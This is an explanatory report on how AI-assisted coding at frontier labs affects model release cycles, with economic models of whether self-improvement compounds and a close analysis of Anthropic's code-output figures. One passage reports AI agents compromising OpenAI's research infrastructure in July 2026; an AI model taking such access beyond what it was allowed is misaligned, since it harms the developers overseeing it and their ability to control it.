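# AI-Assisted Engineering, Faster Model Releases and Whether Iteration Speed Compounds

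## How AI models are developed and released, and where AI helps

AI-assisted engineering is the use of AI systems to write, test and maintain software. Companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), use it on the software that produces their next models. This could create a feedback loop in which a better model speeds up work on its successor, which then arrives earlier or is more capable and speeds up work on the model after that. Writing code is only part of making a model, and often not the slowest part, so the speed of the loop also depends on the other steps.

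### From first experiment to public release

Today's leading models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, an algorithm measures the network's errors on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Developers need data, code to run this procedure, and infrastructure, meaning clusters of chips and the software that coordinates them. They also need compute, a term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, uses for both the number of calculations and the hardware that performs them.

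Long before the final training run, a researcher has an idea, such as a different mix of training data, writes the code for it and tests it on a small model, which uses little computing power. Promising ideas go on to larger tests, because a change that helps a small model may not help a big one. This exploration takes most of the research computing budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The shares were about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures measure spending rather than calculations. A dollar spent on experiments tends to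 buy fewer calculations than a dollar spent on final training, because chips sit idle between runs, after failed jobs and during debugging. Better code could recover some of that lost time.

Pretraining is the first stage of training. Teams collect text and other material, filter it, remove duplicates and train the network on billions or trillions of examples. A language model is trained to predict the text that comes next. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no training as an assistant. The run occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Code divides the calculation among them, and engineers keep the cluster running. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of more than sixty AI development tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, includes monitoring runs, catching problems as they emerge and fixing runs that falter. Developers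 track the pretraining loss, which measures how well the base model compresses text; lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss can help forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. According to Kaplan, reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Developers need code for the practice tasks as well as for the training system, because each task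 requires an environment in which the model can act and a grader to score the result. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an employee of a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand such environments, far more than he could have made by himself.

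Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation. They apply a technique, test the model, and repeat until the results meet their specification. In safety testing, they look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and for signs that the model acts against their intentions. Both kinds of test need compute for inference (running a trained model) and code to set up the tasks and record what happens. Safety work sometimes starts before training ends. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes stricter standards that require evidence of acceptable behaviour throughout training. In August 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to research environments with higher security because of early signs that it might have critical hacking capabilities.

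Before release, engineers connect the model to other components, such as content filters, web access and a chat interface, and secure the computing capacity to serve users. *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also lists legal approval and a marketing plan among the things that take time. Weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement, according to Epoch AI.

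In practice the stages overlap, and Epoch AI warns that real training is much more complicated than pretraining followed by post-training. Developers also keep fine-tuning models after release, so they can produce a new version from the same base model without repeating the full pretraining run.

### Three cycles of different length

Engineers and researchers repeat three cycles of work in the course of all this, at very different speeds.

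| Cycle | Usual length | What fills the time |
|---|---|---|
| Editing and running code | Minutes to hours | Writing a change, running it, reading the errors, fixing them |
| Running an experiment | Hours to weeks | Waiting for chips, training or testing a trial model, interpreting the result |
| Producing a new model | Weeks to months | Pretraining or further post-training, evaluation, safety work, preparing the release |

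AI can shorten one of these without shortening the others. Suppose an experiment takes four hours to code and five days to run. An AI system that does the coding eight times as fast cuts the total from 124 hours to 120.5, a saving of under 3%. The researcher may still gain a good deal by using the freed hours to prepare other experiments and run them side by side, but only if the group has spare chips. This raises experiment throughput, the number of informative experiments a group completes in a given time, even though no single experiment finishes much sooner.

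Pretraining, the longest cycle, depends even less on how quickly engineers write code, because a run ends when the chips have finished the calculation. Developers have so far chosen to make these runs longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that runs should last no more than roughly nine months, since beyond that point a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. More efficient code can shorten a given run, but the developer can also use the gain to train a larger model in the same amount of time.

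Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show that a research group can run experiments at a record rate even when work on its newest models is delayed. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service that training depended on, then restored it under heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Yet in August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Growth in the company's computing power explains some of that increase, so the record doesn't show how much AI tools contributed.

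### From copied snippets to delegated work

The kind of help AI gives engineers has changed since 2021. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into periods. Until 2023, people wrote the code themselves. From 2023, they asked chatbots for short snippets and copied the output into a text editor, but they still had to run the code, work out why it failed and go back with another question.

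Coding agents removed much of that relaying. A coding agent is an AI model with access to tools such as a file editor and a command line, so it can change code, run it, read the error message and try again. Anthropic released a research preview of its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By the middle of 2026, such agents could run for hours and delegate parts of a job to other agents, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. At OpenAI, the total running time of agents in the research organisation overtook total human working time only after the start of June 2026. By mid-August, the ratio was 3.1 agent-workdays to every human workday. This ratio measures how heavily people use the tools but doesn't show how much they get from them, because an hour of an agent's running time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's.

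Most of this help has been with engineering. Toner and colleagues distinguish the tasks of research engineers, who implement experiments, fix bugs and build datasets, from those of research scientists, who form hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Engineering tasks suit agents well because agents can test whether a program runs. In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little context. Claude tested one setting after another, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says such work normally takes two to three days.

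OpenAI's logs also support this. In January 2026 its researchers used agents mainly for research and infrastructure code. By August they also relied on them heavily for technical help and for monitoring runs, and one team had stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments. High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output. People also still had to step in at least once on over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

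In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that the company uses "leading" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. That is close to level 4 on Epoch AI's automation scale of 0 to 5, where level 5 means little or no human involvement.

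### The compounding argument

The idea that AI could build better AI is much older than any of these tools. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in the mid-1960s that the first machine smarter than humans would set off an "intelligence explosion", in a passage that Toner and colleagues quote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later described a "seed AI" designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", a definition quoted in the essay *Lossy self-improvement*. Mollick (2026), a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in June that if even very limited self-improvement is possible, outsiders should see companies ship models and products at a rising pace. He thought he saw this only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

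Mollick's version requires much less than Good's. A released model's weights stay fixed, so it does not rewrite itself while people use it. The company uses one model to improve its tools and then uses those tools to build another, so the loop "closes across release cycles" (SwiftAlerts, *Plotting AI model release cadence*, 2026). Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Some people apply the term to any feedback from models into model development, which has gone on for years. Others reserve it for AI that builds its successor without people, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, stopped using the term in its technical work because people define it so differently. It asks how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which is progress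 that keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power.

Put as a chain, the argument that iteration speed compounds needs five premises:

1. AI raises the amount of working code that engineers produce.
2. With more code, teams finish infrastructure work faster and run more informative experiments.
3. Those gains bring larger model improvements, or bring the same improvements earlier.
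4. The better models soon reach the engineers and researchers who are building the next one.
5. The gain from each round does not shrink too fast from one round to the next.

The fourth premise has the most direct support. Toner and colleagues report that researchers at leading companies often start using new models before the public can, so the loop need not depend on release dates. The first premise also looks broadly sound, although the number of lines of code is a poor measure of the code's value.

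The main doubts concern the second and third premises. Anthropic says that people now produce code faster than colleagues can review it, and OpenAI says that compute may become a more important limit as other limits are removed. But Anthropic also argues that great ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work that agents do well. From this it infers "compounding acceleration" even if people keep choosing the research directions. This inference also depends on the fifth premise, because if each engineer can steer several times as much work, the company moves faster, but its speed keeps rising only if the next model adds a further gain of comparable size.

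Experts disagree about whether faster iteration will compound. At the Georgetown workshop in July 2025, participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards a high degree of automation or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works. METR considers several reasons an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data, compute or experiments, and does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. The most uncertain quantity in METR's model is how much an increase in AI capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in the methods developers use to turn compute into capability.

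## When faster development compounds and when it does not

A company that develops AI faster this year than last may keep speeding up, or it may stay at the new speed. We can tell which by measuring how long each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Suppose a company with a constant staff and chip supply now needs 12 months for each doubling.

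New tools might cut development time to six months and then have no further effect. This one-time speed-up could still matter a great deal. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI that made research ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the progress curve.

In a feedback loop that fades, better models speed up work on their successors, but the help shrinks from round to round. Efficiency might double in 12 months, then in nine, then in eight, with later doublings taking longer again as the easy improvements run out. Under steady exponential growth, every doubling takes 12 months. Under self-sustaining acceleration, each doubling takes less time than the one before. A first drop from 12 months to nine could begin either a fading loop or self-sustaining acceleration, so one fast year doesn't settle which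 of the two a company is in.

### Release intervals with and without a minimum

A simple example with invented numbers shows how a feedback loop can weaken even while engineers keep getting faster. Suppose each release cycle contains two months that engineering speed does not affect, such as waiting for training runs and safety tests to finish, plus four months of engineering at the original speed. The release interval, the time between public releases, is then 2 + 4/s months, where s is engineering speed as a multiple of the original. Suppose also that each new model doubles s.

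| Cycle | Engineering speed | Fixed steps (months) | Engineering (months) | Release interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2× | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4× | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 8× | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Engineering speed grows exponentially in this example, but the interval shrinks by two months, then one, then half a month, and it never drops below the two months that the fixed steps take. By the fourth cycle, further engineering speedups can save only another half a month, while halving the fixed steps would save a month. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic applies this rule to its own organisation.

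If every cycle is instead 20% shorter than the last, the intervals are 6 months, 4.8, 3.84 and so on, which add up to 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months. The first cycle takes a fifth of the 30 months, the second takes a fifth of the remaining 24, and each later cycle takes a fifth of what is left, so there is always room for another. Infinitely many model generations would therefore fit into two and a half years, compared with only 11 in the model with fixed steps.

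The assumption that every part of the cycle can keep shrinking by the same proportion forever is unrealistic. The 11th cycle would last about 20 days, the 21st about two days and the 31st less than six hours, in which the developer would have to train, test and release a new model.

Ord calls the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop the "generation time", and argues that earlier work on AI progress neglected it. Capability can rise towards infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough. If the cycles lasted 6 months, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on (six months divided by the number of the cycle), they would shrink towards zero too slowly. Their sum would grow without limit, so only a finite number would fit into any finite period. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case that meets the requirement. If AI systems doing research double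 the speed of computers, they also double their own speed. The first doubling might take two years, the next one year and the next six months, so the whole infinite series would take four years.

If infinitely many development cycles fit into a finite time, even a fixed gain per cycle is enough to pass any level of capability within that time. But if cycles have a minimum length, no rate of improvement per cycle can produce infinite capability by a fixed date, although growth can still be faster than exponential.

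Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can redesign the software around it in seconds, but the gains soon run out if the model stays the same. A better pretraining method takes months to design, and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so the time between releases is only a rough guide to the generation time.

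### Gain per release and progress per year

A shorter interval speeds up progress only if the releases do not become correspondingly smaller. The relationship is an identity, true by definition:

**progress per year = gain per release ÷ interval in years**

A developer that releases twelve models a year, each 1 point better than the last on some scale of capability, improves no faster than one that releases four, each 3 points better. Both gain 12 points a year.

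In the model with fixed steps, suppose that each release adds 3 points regardless of the interval. Progress then rises from 6 points a year to 9, 12 and 14.4 over the four cycles. It can approach but never exceed 18, so faster engineering at most triples the pace. If the developer instead only splits its work into smaller releases, with gains of 3 points after six months, 2 after four and 1.5 after three, progress stays at 6 points a year. A developer can also accelerate without releasing more often, for example by keeping a six-month interval and raising its gains from 3 points to 4 and then 5.

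Whether such a series counts as acceleration also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the odds that a program beats a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, can be read in a similar way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as the exponential of that score, so each extra point multiplies capability by the same factor. Under that definition, a constant gain of 12 points a year is exponential growth.

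### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The interval model assumes that each new model doubles engineering speed. Cunningham and colleagues ask how large the response to a better model would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no extra staff or computing power. They begin with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, its usual form is:

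**amount added to A per year = L^λ × A^(1 − β)**

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 because people working on the same problems at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The term β (beta) measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as researchers use up the easy ones.

The exponent on A, 1 − β, is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If it is 0.5, a fourfold rise in efficiency only doubles the amount added each year, so the growth rate halves. Each doubling of efficiency then takes longer than the last unless the company puts more effort into research.

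This is usual outside AI. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1, and steady progress has required ever more research effort. Studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms also find that existing knowledge alone is not enough to sustain acceleration.

AI adds a second path by which today's efficiency affects tomorrow's improvements. With the same training compute, higher efficiency produces a more capable model, and a more capable model helps researchers find further improvements. Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and that 1% more capability raises the yearly amount of improvement by 0.6%. The elasticity of the whole path is the product, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, because the second step acts only on what the first step delivers. The direct path from the Jones model operates at the same time, so the two add up:

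**total elasticity = direct path + (efficiency to capability × capability to new improvements)**

With a direct path of 0.5, the total is 0.8. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of efficiency is the amount added each year divided by the level already reached. When the level rises by 1%, the growth rate stays the same if the amount added also rises by 1%, goes up if it rises by more, and goes down if it rises by less.

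The table gives an invented example of each regime. In every example, the first doubling takes 12 months and the direct path is 0.5. The examples differ only in how new improvements respond to capability.

| Path through capability | Total elasticity | Months for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | Growth slows |
| 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 | 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
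| 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 | 1.3 | 12, 9.7, 7.9, 6.4 | Self-sustaining acceleration |

AI helps even in the first row. Without the path through capability, the total would be 0.5 and the doublings would take 12, 17, 24 and 34 months. A company can therefore benefit greatly from its own models while its progress slows. The tentative calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts current feedback below the threshold, though the feedback appears to be strengthening.

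A total just above 1 would also produce little visible acceleration for a long time. At 1.02, each doubling would be only about 1.4% shorter than the last. Ten more doublings would raise efficiency about a thousandfold but shorten the doubling time only from 12 months to 10.4. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* makes the same point about the wider economy, where explosive dynamics close to the threshold could take decades to appear.

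If the elasticities in the third row never changed, the doubling times would add up to about 64 months, after which efficiency would be infinite. This result assumes that every improvement helps with the next one immediately, but developers must first train the better model and put it to use. With a minimum delay, a total above 1 still means faster-than-exponential growth, but efficiency would not become infinite by a fixed date. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case and call the weaker one "self-sustaining acceleration". The compounding argument requires only the weaker one.

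### Full automation and the meaning of recursive self-improvement

Machines able to design better machines would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, though I. J. Good thought they "unquestionably" would. If a company replaced all its researchers with AI systems that did equally good work at the same cost and speed, its progress would at first be as fast as before. Whether it then sped up would depend on how much each improvement helped with the next.

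*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) provides a model that gives a more exact answer, and Ord sets out the algebra. Suppose AI does all the research as well as people would, and let A now stand for the amount of AI labour that a given quantity of computing power can supply. With computing power fixed, doubling A doubles the research labour, so L in the Jones equation rises in proportion to A and the exponent on A becomes 1 − β + λ. This is greater than 1 only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the gain from extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, the exponent is 0.8 and progress slows despite full automation. If β is 0.3 instead, the exponent is 1.3 and progress accelerates. The algebra covers only the gain from having more AI workers. Smarter ones could add to it, so Ord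 treats the model as something of a lower bound.

Past growth rates can help show which case is more likely. In the Jones model, when efficiency grows at a steady rate, the ratio of λ to β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put the ratio above 1. On that estimate, full automation would lead to acceleration. But the estimate measures effort by the number of human researchers. Developers have also rapidly increased the computing power they use for experiments, and counting that increase as effort could lower the ratio.

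The gap between automation and acceleration also explains much of the confusion about the term "recursive self-improvement". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects six decades of definitions for this and related ideas, most of them for terms that only their inventors used. Some of the definitions concern who does the work. Anthropic applies "recursive self-improvement" to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Jack Clark, who co-wrote that definition, has since called it the "maximalist" version and described a "more prosaic" one, in which AI companies begin to see a compounding speed-up in their productivity.

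Even full autonomy comes in degrees. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future course of AI, calls the lowest degree "adequacy", when machines can only just keep a sector going without people. An AI laboratory at that level could build successors to its AI systems but might progress much more slowly than it did with its human staff. "Parity" comes when removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing all the people would. At "supremacy", the work would go better without people.

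Other definitions concern the shape of growth. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* requires a closed loop in which models keep producing new models, each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the process loses no efficiency. It predicts that friction will break these conditions and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect. It gives the example of a researcher who gains a lot from running three or four agents at once but would struggle to find useful tasks for 300. Ord uses the term for any such feedback, even when people do almost all the work or the gains soon fade.

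Two people who use different definitions could agree on every measurement at a company and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there. A fully autonomous laboratory with a total elasticity of 0.8 would meet Anthropic's definition even though its progress was slowing. If people still chose the research directions, a laboratory would not meet that definition, even with a total elasticity of 1.3 and accelerating progress.

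### Why the elasticities change

The examples so far keep each elasticity constant, but real ones change as the technology improves. Suppose that training a model takes two steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step twice as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 75. Making it 100 times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5, and no further progress can bring it below 50. The first step limits the gains just as the fixed two months did. At the start, a 1% improvement in the second step raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. After the 100-fold gain, it raises it by about 0.01%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which the total elasticity exceeds 1 for a time and then falls back unless AI also begins to improve the other step.

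Some improvements also have a ceiling. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already use half of its capacity, better programming can at most double their efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or more and may still have a long way to go. Shortages of good training data, human judgement or computing power for experiments can also weaken the path through capability. Extra AI labour then becomes less valuable the more of it a company has, an effect that World Commerce Review calls "endogenous dampening". AI can offset this effect if it takes over new tasks quickly enough.

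Elasticities can also rise. GPT-2 was hardly more useful to AI researchers than GPT-1, so that improvement did very little for research productivity, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more. Weak feedback in the past is therefore poor evidence that it will stay weak.

Better models also earn more revenue, which pays for chips and data and so creates further feedback loops. The condition above leaves these loops out by holding computing power constant, and including them can push a process over the threshold. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors produces a mathematical singularity within six years.

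An acceleration in algorithmic efficiency might also bring rapid gains in only a narrow range of capabilities. The loop depends only on the capabilities that help improve algorithms, and AI may gain these fastest because a computer can check the results. Abilities that are harder to test, or that have little good training data, could improve much more slowly. The developer's internal measures would then show acceleration while most users noticed little change.

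A single process could pass through all three regimes. In the scenario Ord finds plausible, human research first drives exponential progress. AI then shortens the generation time, so the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as the room for improvement runs out.

One could not tell from measurements taken during an acceleration how long it would last. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third is faster than exponential, but it fits a brief spurt as well as a long acceleration, so a measured elasticity above 1 is limited evidence about the future. Ord would combine it with evidence on how the elasticity is changing and how much further the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times for pretraining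 and reinforcement learning.

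## How much more work AI-written code represents

Much of the public evidence that AI raises engineers' output comes from two figures that Anthropic published in June 2026. Claude's share of merged code rose from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code to above 80% in May, and each engineer was merging about 8 times as much code as before coding agents. Useful work does not necessarily increase in proportion to the amount of code. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated that an Anthropic researcher gets about 2.5 times as much done with coding agents, though some of his colleagues disagree.

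### What the figures count

The 80% figure covers lines in the production codebase that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Company leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic regards 80% as conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's lines and because the remainder includes automatically generated files that neither Claude nor a person wrote. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* objects to the higher figure because people don't usually count all useful code when they talk about how much an engineer has written.

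Neither percentage measures how much more code there is. An engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day might still merge 100, with Claude now writing 80 of them. Another might still write 100 lines a day while Claude adds 400. Claude's share is 80% in both cases, but the second engineer's output has grown fivefold.

The 8-fold figure measures growth, but Anthropic gives two different baselines for it. The opening of *When AI builds itself* compares the present with 2021 to 2025, while the main text compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so any of those years gives about the same baseline. Including 2025 raises the baseline, because output had reached 2.5 times the earlier level by the last quarter of that year. Eight times an average that included 2025 would therefore be more than eight times the 2024 level. Kwa uses 2021 to 2024 as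 the baseline.

Who is counted in the average can also change. Anthropic includes anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. The average would fall if sales staff joined the group by making small changes with Claude's help, and it would rise if occasional contributors stopped, even if nobody worked faster. Kwa thinks a large distortion of this kind is unlikely. Although Anthropic writes of "the typical engineer", the figure is also a mean, so a few people who merge very large amounts of code could account for a good part of the rise.

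Anthropic calls the 8-fold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity, not quality. It adds that it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one motive for padding. The increase is much smaller when measured in pull requests, the bundles of changes that engineers propose for a codebase. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reports a 67% increase in merged pull requests per engineer per day as the company's staff adopted Claude Code. The two counts may cover different periods, and each pull request may now contain more code.

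Engineers at OpenAI also appear to produce more than they used to. Epoch AI examined 7,524 pull requests merged into the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to produce each change without AI, then added up the hours for each working day of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of those days contained at least 24 hours' worth of work, more than anyone could do in a day without AI. The share had been 2% a year earlier and about 1% in the second half of 2025. Still, about three-quarters of the days contained less than 12 hours' worth.

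The three AI judges agreed well on which changes were bigger but not on how big they were. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different.

### From lines of code to research output

Kwa's calculation is about researcher uplift, the factor by which AI help multiplies what a researcher gets done in a given time. It divides a researcher's job into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and combines the two with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

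**research output = code^c × other work^(1 − c)**

Here c is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If the amount of code rises 8-fold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^c. Kwa sets c at one half, roughly the median answer from people he asked, which gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This first version assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one and that AI helps only with coding.

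The formula also assumes that researchers who can code faster still spend half their time coding, but that share may change. If code and other work are complements, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, and researchers will spend less of their time coding. If they are substitutes, so that code can replace other work, researchers will spend more time coding because they now get more from it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. Kwa calculated what each value would imply, given the 8-fold rise in code output.

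| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed compared with before | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2, because the amount of code equals coding speed multiplied by coding time. With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers must be coding about 23 times as fast, since they produce 8 times the code in about a third of the time. The extra code is worth little, but the freed hours let them do about 1.7 times as much other work. With an elasticity of 2, the extra code is worth more, but researchers code only about 5 times as fast and do a third as much other work as before.

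This near-perfect balance is partly luck, because the effect of the elasticity cancels out when code output has risen by a factor of e², about 7.4, and Anthropic's factor of 8 is close to that. If output had risen 50-fold, the assumption about complements and substitutes would matter a great deal.

The 8-fold rise also counts against the idea that other work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose every research result needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instantaneous, researchers could spend the half of their time that coding used to take on other work, which would at most double it. They would then need only twice as much code, not eight times as much. Kwa also finds an elasticity of 0.3 implausible, because it would mean that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time on coding. But this reasoning doesn't hold if people merge code that their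 research does not need.

The estimate depends much more on how much of the job was originally coding. The simple formula gives an uplift of exactly 2 if the coding share was one third, and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa says his uncertainty about the share is substantial and that a fuller analysis should vary the share. Anthropic's figure also includes contributors who do no research. If they account for most of the extra code, research has sped up less than the formula suggests.

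### Easy, wordy and barely useful code

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a script for a quick chart, more than code in which a mistake could ruin a large experiment. Kwa models this by assuming that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two. To produce 8 times as many lines overall, they would have to write low-stakes code about 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. The value of their code would rise only about 6-fold, because so many of the new lines are low-stakes, and the uplift would be 2.5. If low-stakes code took up 30% to 90% of coding time before AI, the uplift would be between about 2.3 and 2.7.

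AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and others without it. Their finished changes were an estimated 1.83 times as long when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code has grown wordier by the same factor of 1.83, the 8-fold rise in lines is a 4.4-fold rise in functionality. Adjusting for both this and the split between low-stakes and high-stakes code lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08.

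Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. Output per contributor rose from 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI already wrote most of the code when that rise began, and newer Claude models do not seem much wordier than the ones they replaced, so longer code cannot explain most of the later growth. But researchers who no longer have time to read their code may not notice that it is bloated.

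Some AI-written code works but does little for research. At METR, Kwa has seen colleagues build a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. An earlier Anthropic study, which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they use Claude, found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were small fixes that people would normally put off. Such fixes can be useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 of them, which cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. But if the company would never have assigned an engineer to the problem for that long, solving it was worth less than four years of work.

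Kwa's model partly accounts for this, since each further line of code adds less value than the one before. It also sets a minimum value for minor code. Most people get less than a 25-fold speed-up on minor code, so code that would take an hour by hand still takes them at least a twenty-fifth of an hour. They could spend that time on core code instead, so the minor code must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of core work. This assumes people use their time well. Kwa accepts that they may write extra code because it has become more fun, and expects this distortion to grow as the tools improve.

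Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, gives these discounts more weight. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, then Anthropic's engineers produce roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, not 8 times. Kwa's simple formula would convert that to an uplift of about 1.6. Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure.

| Assumption about the 8-fold rise in code | Researcher uplift |
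|---|---|
| All lines are worth the same | 2.8 |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more | 2.3–2.7 |
| As above, and AI code is 1.83 times as long | 1.8–2.1 |
| Useful code rose only 2.5-fold | 1.6 |
| All lines are worth the same, and AI also makes other work 1.3 times as productive | 3.2 |

As the last row shows, the other estimates allow for no help outside coding, although researchers also use AI to read papers, analyse data and write. Anthropic could narrow the range with its own records, for example by measuring what its code does and how its staff divide their time. Outsiders have seen little of this information. Anthropic gave evaluators access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

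### Asking the staff

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much output with it as without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. In Kwa's formula, an uplift of 4 would require 8 times as much code, with no drop in the code's value, and twice as much of all other work. Anthropic expects the true figure in March was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

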